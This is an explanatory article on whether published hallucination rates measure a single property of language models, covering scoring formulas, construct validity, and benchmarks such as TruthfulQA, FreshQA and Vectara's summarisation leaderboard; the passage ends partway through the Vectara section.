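# Does a hallucination rate measure one property of a language model?

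## What a hallucination rate counts and how a measure is validated

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing word by word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. These models sometimes produce confident, plausible statements that are false or unsupported by the document the user supplied. Researchers call this hallucination, and a hallucination rate expresses how often it happens as a percentage. Model developers, academics and independent testing firms all publish such rates. Rates for the same model can differ widely because the tests count different failures and treat "I don't know" differently. Whether these rates measure the same property is a question about measurement, of a kind psychologists have studied since the 1950s.

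Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a small example of hallucination in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for, and all three gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund whose initials do not match the letters, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

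### Factuality and faithfulness

The PGGB answers are easy to grade, but other cases depend on what the grader treats as the truth. Suppose a user gives a model a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, use this case to show how two research communities could grade the same reply in opposite ways. Summarisation researchers might call it a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while researchers who work on general question answering might not, because it is true.

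A statement is factual if it agrees with the facts about the world, and faithful if it agrees with a text the model was given. The reply about Holmes is factual but unfaithful, while a summary that accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake is faithful but false.

The word has shifted between these meanings. Liu and colleagues trace it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any passage in a summary that the original article did not support, even if the passage was true. Once models answered questions from memory, without a source text, people also used the word for fluent but false statements about the world, and lately they have used it for actions of AI agents that do not fit their instructions or surroundings. *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a survey from 2025, adds logical fallacies as a separate category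 alongside failures of factuality and faithfulness. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, cite a search of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage, and an audit of research papers with a similar result.

Liu and colleagues think one definition can cover all of this. Whoever builds a test has to specify a reference world (what is true for the purposes of the test), the part of that world available to the model, and a policy for conflicts between sources. Each claim in the model's output is then true, false or unknown, and the output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In one of their examples, an article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations. A model summarizing the article gives the right figure but writes that the company beat expectations. With the article as the sole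 authority, the second claim is false, so the whole summary counts as a hallucination.

The unified definition classifies whole outputs, so a summary with one false claim among forty counts the same as a summary that is false throughout, and longer outputs have more chances to fail. Summarisation researchers count a true remark as a hallucination if the article never made it, but the unified definition does so only if the tester's policy treats everything absent from the article as false. The framework makes such choices explicit, which is its proposers' main argument for it, but it does not make rates computed under different choices comparable.

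### Three outcomes and the rates built from them

Short factual questions with a single right answer avoid most of these difficulties. A grader can mark each response as correct, incorrect, or abstained, meaning that the model declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues call this scheme deliberately simple. It has no category for a hedged answer, such as one that opens with "I would guess".

Even when the facts are settled and every response has been graded, there is more than one way to compute a hallucination rate. For example, on a test of 100 questions, model A might answer all of them, getting 60 right and 40 wrong, while model B gets 20 right and 40 wrong and abstains on 40.

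| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 60% | 20% |
| Error rate | incorrect ÷ all questions | 40% | 40% |
| Error rate among attempts | incorrect ÷ (correct + incorrect) | 40% | 67% |
| Error share of non-correct responses | incorrect ÷ (incorrect + abstained) | 100% | 50% |

The two models have the same error rate. A has a lower error rate among attempts, but errors make up half as large a share of B's non-correct responses as of A's.

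Each figure is useful for some purpose. Someone who plans to ask a model the whole list of questions and wants to know how many false answers to expect needs the error rate, which gives 40 for either model. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer they already have needs the error rate among attempts, which for B is two in three. The error share of non-correct responses measures restraint. It is the fraction of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. This measure behaves oddly at the extremes. A never abstains, so its figure is 100%, and it would still be 100% if A had answered 99 of the 100 questions correctly.

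People use the name "hallucination rate" for different rows of this table. Kalai and colleagues use it for incorrect answers as a share of all questions. In AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the firm Artificial Analysis, it means incorrect answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. One headline could therefore report a rate of 40% for both A and B, and another could report 100% for A and 50% for B, even if every answer was graded the same way in both.

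The three counts add up to the number of questions, so only two of them can vary independently. If a is the accuracy and e is the error rate, then the error rate among attempts is e/(a + e), and the error share of non-correct responses is e/(1 − a). A reader who has the accuracy and any one of the three rates can ordinarily work out the other two, but cannot do so from one rate alone.

### What a wrong answer costs

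A penalty score specifies how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which none of these rates does. It gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for an incorrect one, where L is a number the tester chooses. Examiners have long used such schemes to discourage people from guessing.

The penalty determines when answering pays. Suppose the chance that an answer is right is p. Answering earns 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

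p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining earns 0 for certain. Answering is the better bet when p − L(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p(1 + L) > L, or

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

The threshold t is 50% when L = 1 (the version known as the net score), 75% when L = 3 and 90% when L = 9. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before they answer, uses a penalty of 4, so its threshold is 80%. When L = 0, the score is plain accuracy and the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues think this is a large part of why hallucination persists. They looked at ten prominent evaluations and found that only one gave credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

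A tester can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns these scores into those of the penalty scheme. With t = 0.75, the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3.

With the penalty applied, A scores 60 − 40L over 100 questions and B scores 20 − 40L. A leads by 40 points whatever the penalty, because the two models made the same number of errors. (Once L exceeds 1.5, a model that abstained on every question would beat both.) A penalty can reverse the order of two models only if the one with more correct answers also has more wrong ones. B therefore does better on the error share of non-correct responses, although no penalty, however severe, would put it ahead of A. This is a reason to be cautious about treating that share as an overall measure of a model.

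Choosing L requires a judgement about how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a made-up capacity limit for an elevator could do a great deal. Evaluations also differ in whether the model is given any information about the penalty. The evaluation in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* gave the systems only the questions and applied the penalty afterwards, in order to measure the abstention behaviour that customers would get. Kalai and colleagues instead propose an open rubric, meaning a test that includes the scoring rule in the question.

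A hallucination rate depends on how much the model knows, how well its confidence tracks its chance of being right, and how much confidence it needs before it answers. A model could be strong on one of these and weak on another, so "the tendency to hallucinate" may not be a single property.

### Construct validity

Psychologists call a property like this a construct, which means that researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from test scores. Extraversion and mathematical ability are examples. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers could not check a personality questionnaire by observing personality directly.

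Researchers can check how tests relate to one another. Convergent validity requires that tests of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity requires that they agree less with tests of other constructs. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, illustrates both with two mathematics benchmarks (standard sets of questions with a scoring method), MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the other. But if MATH scores track scores on geography or history trivia just as closely, the agreement between MATH and FrontierMath is no evidence for a specifically mathematical ability, because it may reflect a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

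For language models, this second requirement is the harder one to meet, because scores on different tasks tend to correlate. Kearns reviews two earlier statistical studies of benchmark scores. In one, with 29 models, the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. In the other, with 591 models, it was 0.73, and a single general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in results. Kearns suspects that such factors are mostly stand-ins for model size, because bigger models do better at most things. The evidence for this is mixed. One of the factors in the first study had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, but size explained only a quarter of the variation in the second study's general factor. The possibility still matters for hallucination, because two hallucination tests could rank a mixed group of large and small models alike without measuring anything about hallucination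 in particular.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. BBQ-accuracy is supposed to measure social bias, but its ranking was more like those from reasoning benchmarks than those from other bias benchmarks.

Few benchmark designers run checks of this sort. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how benchmarks are designed, starting with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, three in machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three in language processing (2020 to 2024). A keyword search for language model benchmarks cut these to 2,189. A language model (GPT-4o mini) screened out articles that plainly did not qualify, which left 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. The reviewers recorded how each article defined the phenomenon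 it set out to measure, what tasks and scoring it used, and what support it gave for its claims.

Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon. Of these definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the phenomenon had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 16.0% of articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53.4%) presented some evidence for the validity of the benchmark, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, which can be used to judge convergent validity.

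These counts are somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers coded the same articles, in a sample of 46, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect). The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released outside conferences, and several of the best-known hallucination tests come from companies. Still, the gaps are too wide to be explained by inconsistent coding, and "hallucination" is a contested term about as clearly as any word in the field.

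### A common cause or a composite

Bean and colleagues also found that the phenomenon being measured was treated as a composite of several abilities in 61.2% of the benchmarks and as a single whole in 36.5%. This distinction bears directly on hallucination and determines what kind of evidence a validator should look for.

Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, describe the two possibilities. In the first, called a reflective model, the construct causes its indicators, as when melancholia produces low mood, tiredness and bad sleep. Each indicator y equals λη + ε, where η is the construct, λ is the strength of its effect on that indicator, and ε is error. Since the indicators share a cause, they should rise and fall together. They are more or less interchangeable, so dropping one should not change what the total means.

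In the second, a formative model, the indicators make up the construct: η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ, where the γs are weights and ζ stands for whatever the list leaves out. Life stress, for example, is made up of events such as job loss, divorce and a death in the family. Losing a job need not make a bereavement more likely, so there is no reason to expect the indicators to correlate. The total is a composite index, and dropping an indicator changes what it means.

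The anaesthetist Virginia Apgar proposed the Apgar score, probably the best-known composite in medicine, in 1952 as a quick way to judge the condition of a newborn. *The Apgar Score and Infant Mortality* describes how a clinician gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, then adds them up. A total of 7 or more means the baby is in good to excellent condition. The score is useful because it combines several signs that call for attention, and it does not depend on a single hidden property that causes them all.

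The five signs are also not equally informative. In *Assessing the postnatal condition*, Mense, Nögel and colleagues (2025) used data on 2,093 newborns, mostly very premature, to correlate each sign at one minute of age with the number of resuscitation measures the baby was receiving at five minutes. The strength of the correlation was between 0.44 and 0.52 for heart rate, breathing, reflexes and muscle tone, but only 0.21 for skin colour. A simple sum still gives a point for colour the same weight as a point for breathing.

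The example is imperfect. Mense and colleagues point out that heart rate affects both colour and tone, so the parts do correlate to some degree in real babies. The parts of a composite can be unrelated, but they don't have to be, so correlation among them does not by itself prove a common cause.

It is also not always clear which model fits. *Judging the Neonatal Abstinence Syndrome Assessment Tools to Guide Future Tool Development* (Westgate and Gomez-Pomar, 2017) discusses scores for drug withdrawal in newborns. Withdrawal causes the symptoms, which suggests the first model. But the symptoms vary so much from infant to infant that they correlate poorly, and by the first model's standards the existing scores would all be invalid. Westgate and Gomez-Pomar recommend treating the scores as composites and judging them by whether they help clinicians decide when to treat.

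A hallucination rate could be of either type. Something like a disposition to assert without grounds may underlie invented citations, repeated misconceptions and unsupported lines in summaries, in which case any decent test would measure it. Or those failures may have separate causes and share only the name "hallucination". A combined figure might still be useful, as the Apgar score is, but its author would have to justify the choice of parts and the weight given to each, and a good result on one part would not guarantee good results on the others.

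### One trait or more than one

Item response theory gives this question a sharper statistical form. It is a family of models from educational and psychological testing that explain each single answer by a trait of the respondent and by properties of the question. The simplest member has one parameter per question:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the respondent's latent trait, an unobserved quantity that researchers estimate from the whole pattern of answers, and b is the difficulty of the question. The chance of a correct answer is 50% when θ equals b, 73% when θ is one unit above b, 88% when θ is two units above b, and 27% when θ is one unit below b.

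Under the formula, a language model with a higher θ than another has a better chance on every question, whatever its difficulty or subject, and the other model can do better only by luck. Adding a second trait removes this constraint. One model may have more knowledge while another is more likely to answer when uncertain, and which looks better then depends on the question and the scoring.

Desai and colleagues use this to test pairs of benchmarks. They pool all their models' answers on both benchmarks and hide a fifth of them. They then fit the formula to the rest twice, once with a single θ per model across both benchmarks and once with a separate θ per model for each benchmark. They measure how well each version predicts the hidden answers by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the fitted formula ranks a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen incorrect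 one. If separate traits don't improve the AUC, one trait describes the pair just as well. A clear improvement suggests that the benchmarks measure different things.

The procedure has two limits when the benchmarks concern hallucination. First, it codes a correct answer as 1 and anything else as 0, so it treats an abstention the same as a falsehood and loses the distinction between models A and B. Second, as Avila and colleagues remark, analyses with item response theory nearly always assume that the construct causes its indicators. A composite index would be expected to fail a one-trait test, and that failure would not be evidence against it.

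### What would count as evidence

If hallucination rates all measure one property, tests built around different failures should rank the same models in roughly the same order. These tests should agree more closely with each other than with tests of general knowledge or reasoning, even among models of similar size. A single trait should predict held-out answers about as well as separate traits do. Changing one model in a way that reduces the shared property should also lower its rate on all the tests. This last prediction may be the most telling, because model size alone could less easily produce that result.

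If hallucination rates measured several properties, model rankings would differ between tests by more than sampling error. The differences would depend on the type of failure, so summarisation tests would produce similar rankings to each other but different ones from tests of recall. Separate traits would predict scores better than a single shared trait. A training method that cut false answers to trivia questions might leave unsupported claims in summaries unchanged or make them worse. If two models swapped ranks whenever the tester changed how abstentions were counted, that would be evidence that knowledge and willingness to answer both affect the score and vary separately.

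Weak agreement between benchmarks is, alone, harder to interpret than strong, patterned disagreement. Desai and colleagues note that when two benchmarks with the same stated subject fail to correlate, one of them may be a bad test, or both may be good tests of different things that share a name. Agreement can also mislead, because in some of their comparisons, benchmarks with the same design or answer format resembled each other more than benchmarks on the same subject did. Telling these possibilities apart requires looking at what the models do in each test and how its graders score the results.

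## Popular misconceptions and changed facts: TruthfulQA and FreshQA

TruthfulQA (2021) and FreshQA (2023) both test factuality with short questions and give the model no text to work from. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so a model can go wrong by repeating what people often write. Half of FreshQA's questions concern facts that change over time, so a model may give an answer that used to be true. Researchers have used both tests to measure hallucination, although a model can make either error without inventing anything.

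### Questions that invite a false belief

A model can state a falsehood because it learned too little from its training text. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14812 when asked for 1,241 × 123, which is 152,643. A model can also state a falsehood because it learned the text well and the text is wrong. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls this second kind an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is likely given the model's training text. One example is GPT-3's claim that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis.

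Lin and colleagues wrote TruthfulQA's 817 questions, which span 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They began with questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and removed those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, without trying them on the model first. More than half of the questions were therefore selected for being difficult for GPT-3, so its results overstate how often it would repeat misconceptions elsewhere.

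The graders judged each answer on truthfulness and informativeness. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would score 100% for truthfulness. An answer is informative if it helps resolve the question. The truthfulness score is therefore 100% minus the error rate, while the share of answers that are both truthful and informative is close to accuracy.

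A person with internet access answered 94% of a sample of 250 TruthfulQA questions truthfully, and 87% of the answers were both truthful and informative. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, answered 58% of questions truthfully, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. With the standard prompt, those figures were 20% and 18%. Nearly all of the improvement in truthfulness came from answers that avoided the question.

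### Why larger models did worse

TruthfulQA became well known for finding that larger models were less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. In one example, Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of four sizes what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest model's answer was, in effect, that you smash a mirror, while the largest model's was that you will have seven years of bad luck.

The small model's reply is truthful only because it contains no claim. The full results for GPT-3 show how much such replies affect truthfulness scores. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of informative answers that were false, which is roughly the error rate among attempts.

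| GPT-3 size (parameters) | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative | False share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 80% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 78% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 80% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 81% |

Truthfulness fell by almost half as the models grew, but the error rate among informative answers hardly changed. The larger models were less truthful mostly because they gave informative answers more often.

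Lin and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version, in which a model cannot avoid the question. The larger models still did worse, so avoidance isn't the whole explanation. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the 6-billion-parameter model scored 12 points below the 125-million-parameter one. They also made control questions by changing one to three words in each question, so that it asked about ordinary trivia instead of a popular misconception, and the larger models did better on these. Both results are what one would expect if the models were imitating their training text.

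Lin and colleagues later added results for models from other groups, including Anthropic, DeepMind (Gopher) and OpenAI (InstructGPT), and at the largest sizes the multiple-choice scores rose with size again. Anthropic's model had been trained to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, its scores fell with size, as GPT-3's had. The early finding was about models trained only to imitate text, and it does not carry over to today's chatbots, which receive much further training.

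### What a TruthfulQA score is worth now

Researchers still use TruthfulQA. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) ran 16 older open models on a multiple-choice version of it and on several other benchmarks. Their main results cover six of these models. Two of Meta's Llama models, tuned for conversation, scored 33% and 39% on TruthfulQA, and the other four models scored between 20% and 23%. The same two also scored highest on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, and on Wiki-FACTOR, where the task is to identify the factually correct continuation of a passage.

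This is some evidence that TruthfulQA scores track general capability, which would weaken the test's discriminant validity. But six models are too few to be sure, and the two leading models differ from the rest in both age and training, either of which could explain the result.

TruthfulQA's answer key has a known error margin. Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to choose between a true and a false reference answer for 100 questions, and the researcher disagreed with the key on 7. Lin and colleagues also marked as false 6% of the answers from a second outsider, who had internet access. They suspect that some of these disagreements were mistakes the outsiders made in a hurry. Even so, a difference between two models that both score above about 93% could come from errors in the key.

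Parts of the answer key can also go out of date. Some questions ask about the law, such as what anyone in the United States can legally carry, and one asks which rules all artificial intelligences "currently" follow. The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen them in training. The automatic grader, a version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues trained on human judgements, matched human judgements on 90% to 96% of answers from the main model families. But it tended to misgrade long or qualified answers, which today's chatbots often give.

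### Facts that change

The key to FreshQA has to change, because the facts do. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, collected 600 questions, used 500 of them for testing, and divided them equally among four types:

- **Never-changing:** the answer almost never changes. What breed of dog was Queen Elizabeth II famous for keeping?
- **Slow-changing:** the answer typically changes over several years. How many vehicle models does Tesla offer?
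- **Fast-changing:** the answer typically changes within a year. Which game won the Spiel des Jahres award most recently?
- **False-premise:** the question assumes something untrue. In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? (He was not allowed to play.)

Vu and colleagues graded every response twice. Relaxed grading covers only the main answer. Strict grading also requires every other claim in the response to be true and up to date. Both require a definite answer, so an abstention earns no credit. If a question has a false premise, the response earns credit only if it points out the mistake. The table shows the percentage of responses that earned credit on 26 April 2023. Flan-PaLM is a Google model from that time.

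| Model and grading | Never-changing | Slow-changing | Fast-changing | False-premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM, strict | 55.6 | 24.8 | 10.4 | 2.4 |
| Flan-PaLM, relaxed | 55.6 | 24.8 | 10.4 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4, strict | 64.3 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4, relaxed | 69.0 | 35.2 | 14.4 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4 with search results, strict | 94.4 | 77.6 | 59.2 | 71.0 |

Which model looks better depends on the type of question and on the grading. GPT-4 was far ahead on questions with false premises. On questions about slow-changing facts, Flan-PaLM led by 21 points under strict grading, but GPT-4 led by 10 points under relaxed grading.

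GPT-4 scored 4% because it often gave the right answer with a warning that its knowledge ended in September 2021, and strict grading rejects such a response unless the fact plainly cannot have changed. For example, a response that the United Nations had 193 members as of September 2021 passes relaxed grading but fails strict grading, although 193 was still correct. Vu and colleagues suggest using the gap between the relaxed and strict scores to measure hallucination, but for GPT-4 that gap partly measures how often it gave an honest warning.

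Accuracy on changing facts also doesn't separate abstentions from false answers. GPT-4 declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions and ChatGPT declined 16%, yet their strict accuracy scores were 12.0% and 7.2%. The two models differ much more in how often they give false answers than in accuracy.

A model can even get credit for relying on outdated information. *Succession* had won the most recent Emmy for best drama when Vu and colleagues wrote, but it had also won in 2020, so a model that knew nothing about events after 2021 could still give the right answer.

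The search results in the last row of the table come from FreshPrompt, a method that puts Google results into the prompt, ordered from oldest to newest. Vu and colleagues also tried telling the model to check the question's premise before answering. With GPT-3.5 and search results, this raised the strict score on false-premise questions from 36% to 60% but lowered the score on ordinary questions from 63% to 27%. GPT-4 gained 6 points on false-premise questions and lost 3 on ordinary ones. At least for GPT-3.5, the instruction reduced one kind of failure but made another much worse, which is hard to reconcile with a single underlying tendency to hallucinate.

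FreshQA's maintainers promised regular updates and gave each question a date for its next review. Between updates, some answers can be wrong, and a question can move from one type to another. FreshQA scores from 2023 and 2026 therefore come from different tests, even if every question is worded the same.

### One outdated answer, graded twice

Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive before Enrique Lores took the post on 1 March 2026. Suppose a model's training data ends in January 2026, and in August someone asks it who runs PayPal. The table shows how four possible responses would be graded using the answer key for each date.

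| Response | Key for January 2026 | Key for August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrique Lores | Incorrect | Correct |
| Alex Chriss | Correct | Incorrect |
| An invented name | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| "I don't know" | Abstained | Abstained |

A test given in August uses the August answer key, which marks both Chriss and the invented name wrong. Suppose the test has 100 such questions, all about posts that changed hands after January. Model C names the January holder 60 times and invents 10 names, while Model D names the January holder 10 times and invents 60 names. Both abstain on the other 30 questions. Both models therefore have an accuracy of 0% and an error rate of 70%, and errors make up 70% of their non-correct responses. None of these rates distinguishes the models, although C has learned many facts that were true in January and D mostly makes names up. With the January key, C's accuracy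 would be 60% and D's would be 10%.

The remedy is an answer key with dates, which can separate outdated answers from invented ones. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, built one from Wikidata, an open database, listing in order all the people or firms that held each of 1,342 positions. When a model names the wrong holder, they can check whether that name appears anywhere in the list. Llama 2, whose training data ends in September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when the governor was Josh Shapiro. Wolf had held the office earlier, so the answer is outdated. The model also named a coach of the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026 who appears nowhere in the club's list, so they count that answer as an invention. HalluLens, a benchmark that defines hallucination by reference to the training data, would also treat these two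 answers differently.

### Current models, with and without search

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested whether outdated answers become rare when chatbots can search the web. It used 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported by the developers of the models tested. The test covered GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, and six configurations of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

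Without search, Luna still got 23% of open questions right because some changes were predictable. With search, the models' accuracy ranged from 86% to 95%. Walters and colleagues leave abstentions out of these figures, so the error rate among attempts was 5% to 14%.

The remaining errors often occurred when the model had not opened the pages it found. Across the controlled tests, answers based only on the short extracts in search results were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. For sports questions put to the open-weight models, the figures were 20.2% and 2.1%. In one case, in August 2026, the model was asked whether Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. It searched once, opened none of the 18 results, and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's own website.

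Models that skip the pages may also be weaker in other ways, so those percentages do not show that reading prevents the error. A smaller experiment tests this more directly. Google's gemma-4-31b endorsed an outdated claim about an athlete's club in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the relevant page itself, and in none when the page was already in the prompt. The smaller qwen3-8b improved only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so providing the correct text did not always override what the model had learned.

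Search helps less in specialised fields. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and ChatGPT 5.1 on 115 questions about laws that had changed since the models' cutoffs. Without search, Claude scored 0.08 to 0.11 out of 1 on legal reasoning and on applying the right version of the law, and ChatGPT scored 0.18 to 0.21. Scores across all measures ranged from 0.25 to 0.67 with web search and from 0.78 to 0.88 with a curated collection of statutes. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) found that a search service can also answer from an old stored copy of a page.

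A rate of outdated answers therefore depends on the model, its search tool and the date of the test. The same model could go from mostly wrong to mostly right when someone turns search on.

### Separating the reasons for not knowing

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, September 2026) compares how models behave when they lack an answer for different reasons. The researchers wrote 3,000 questions, 750 in each of four categories. Two categories test gaps in factual knowledge: one asks about people, places and works that do not exist, and the other about real but obscure facts. A third asks about events after the training cutoff. The fourth supplies a short document, such as a medical or financial report, with one value blacked out, and asks for that value.

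They put the questions to 14 models in August 2026, with search and extended reasoning switched off. A program sorted each response into one of four groups: abstained, hedged, correct without qualification, or wrong without qualification. The overall score combines three quantities:

0.30 × (share abstained or hedged) + 0.45 × (1 − share wrong without qualification) + 0.25 × calibration,

where calibration measures how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy on the questions it answered outright. The middle term is 1 minus an error rate, and it has the largest weight because Şenol and colleagues judged an outright falsehood to be the costliest response. Overall scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet.

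| Category | Correct without qualification, all models | Correlation with scores on fabricated entities |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated entities | 0% (impossible by design) | – |
| Obscure facts | 23.6% | 0.91 |
| Events after the cutoff | 4.8% | 0.95 |
| Values missing from a document | 0% (impossible by design) | −0.14 |

Obscure facts were the hardest category, with a mean score of 0.40, and missing values were the easiest, with 0.68. Scores on fabricated entities varied most, from 0.11 to 0.93. The correlations suggest that a model that declines to describe a non-existent institute also tends to decline questions about events it cannot know about, but may still fill in a missing value. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on fabricated entities and first on missing values, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on fabricated entities and eleventh on missing values.

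The correlation of −0.14 (confidence interval −0.55 to 0.31) may not mean that admitting gaps in one's knowledge and admitting gaps in a document are separate abilities. On a subset of the documents, the models held back in 96.6% of cases, which leaves little room for them to differ. A model that held back on 98% of the 750 questions would get 0.735 from the first two terms of the score, and the rest, up to 0.25, would depend on the confidence it stated for about 15 false answers. Rankings in this category may therefore be largely noise, which would keep the correlation near zero even if the two abilities were related.

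The correlations could also be high because the models that did well on the first three rows decline most questions. Şenol and colleagues checked this for the documents by putting the missing values back, and the models then answered 99.2% correctly. They ran no such check with real institutes, well-known facts or events before the cutoff. Scores in the three categories may therefore reflect willingness to answer rather than a specific ability to recognise the limits of one's knowledge.

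The grading program also adds some error. Two people graded 560 of the responses and agreed closely (0.91 after correcting for chance), but the program's agreement with the final human grades was only 0.41. It counted too many cautious responses as outright answers, and the size of this error differed between Claude and the other models. The broad ranking is more trustworthy than the scores, because the four Claude models kept the top four places under the human grades, although no model had more than 40 responses in the sample.

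### Should outdated answers count as hallucinations?

The case for counting outdated answers in an error rate is that they mislead users, as invented answers do, so leaving them out would make the rate too low. Someone who writes to the wrong chief executive or relies on a repealed law isn't helped by the answer having once been true. An outdated answer may even be harder to catch than an invented one, because a quick check can turn up old articles that confirm it.

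Separating outdated answers, popular misconceptions and invented answers helps a developer know what to fix. More recent text corrects an outdated answer, as do search results that the model actually uses. A popular misconception comes from training text that was wrong when it was written, and a careless search can find the same myth again. An invented answer is often a guess, and a model that could detect its own uncertainty could abstain instead.

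A confidence threshold works poorly for the other two. It helps only if the model's confidence reflects its chance of being right on the day of the question. Elbadry and colleagues tested six small models and found that standard measures of uncertainty were little or no better than chance at identifying facts that had changed since training (AUCs of 0.49 to 0.57). A cutoff on one such measure, set to flag the least certain answers, missed 55% of the outdated answers.

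Models also seem to repeat misconceptions consistently. When Ganesh and colleagues varied the prompt, most errors on TruthfulQA stayed the same, whereas many on Med-HALT changed, as guesses would. The comparison is imperfect because they changed the order of the worked examples in the TruthfulQA prompts but the order of the answer options in Med-HALT. Still, a method that looks for inconsistent answers will miss an error that the model repeats every time.

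However, the causes partly overlap. Elbadry and colleagues found that the parts of the network that retrieve facts behaved much alike whether an answer was outdated or invented, although a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could tell the two apart with AUCs of 0.89 to 0.99. The remedies overlap too. Search results raised GPT-4's strict score on FreshQA's never-changing questions by 30 points, so search does more than update facts. Abstaining also prevents a false answer whatever its cause, as when GPT-4 refused to answer fast-changing questions.

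The two positions conflict only if a test must publish a single number. Users need a total that includes outdated answers, while developers need those answers counted separately. With a dated answer key, testers can report both from the same responses, but with the usual key, which has one correct answer per question, they can report only the total.

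## Faithfulness to a supplied text: Vectara's leaderboard and FACTS

In a test of faithfulness, the tester gives the model a document and checks the model's statements against that document alone, so the test doesn't need an answer key that is updated as facts change. Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, has published one of the best-known tests of this kind since 2023. Google DeepMind's FACTS tests also measure faithfulness, but they include questions that models answer from memory as well, so their results can show whether models that do well at one task also do well at the other.

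### From a document to a percentage

Vectara produces its hallucination rate in three steps:

1. The model receives an article and a prompt asking for a concise, factual summary. The prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge, and limits the summary to 20% of the article's length.
2. HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), a classifier that Vectara trained to judge whether a text supports a summary, gives the summary a score between 0 and 1. Any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
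3. Vectara divides the number of hallucinated summaries by the number of articles the model summarised.

The prompt also gives the model a sentence to use if it cannot summarise the text. Vectara excludes these refusals from the hallucination rate and separately reports an answer rate, the share of articles the model did summarise. The hallucination rate is therefore an error rate among attempts, where each attempt is a whole summary rather than a short answer.

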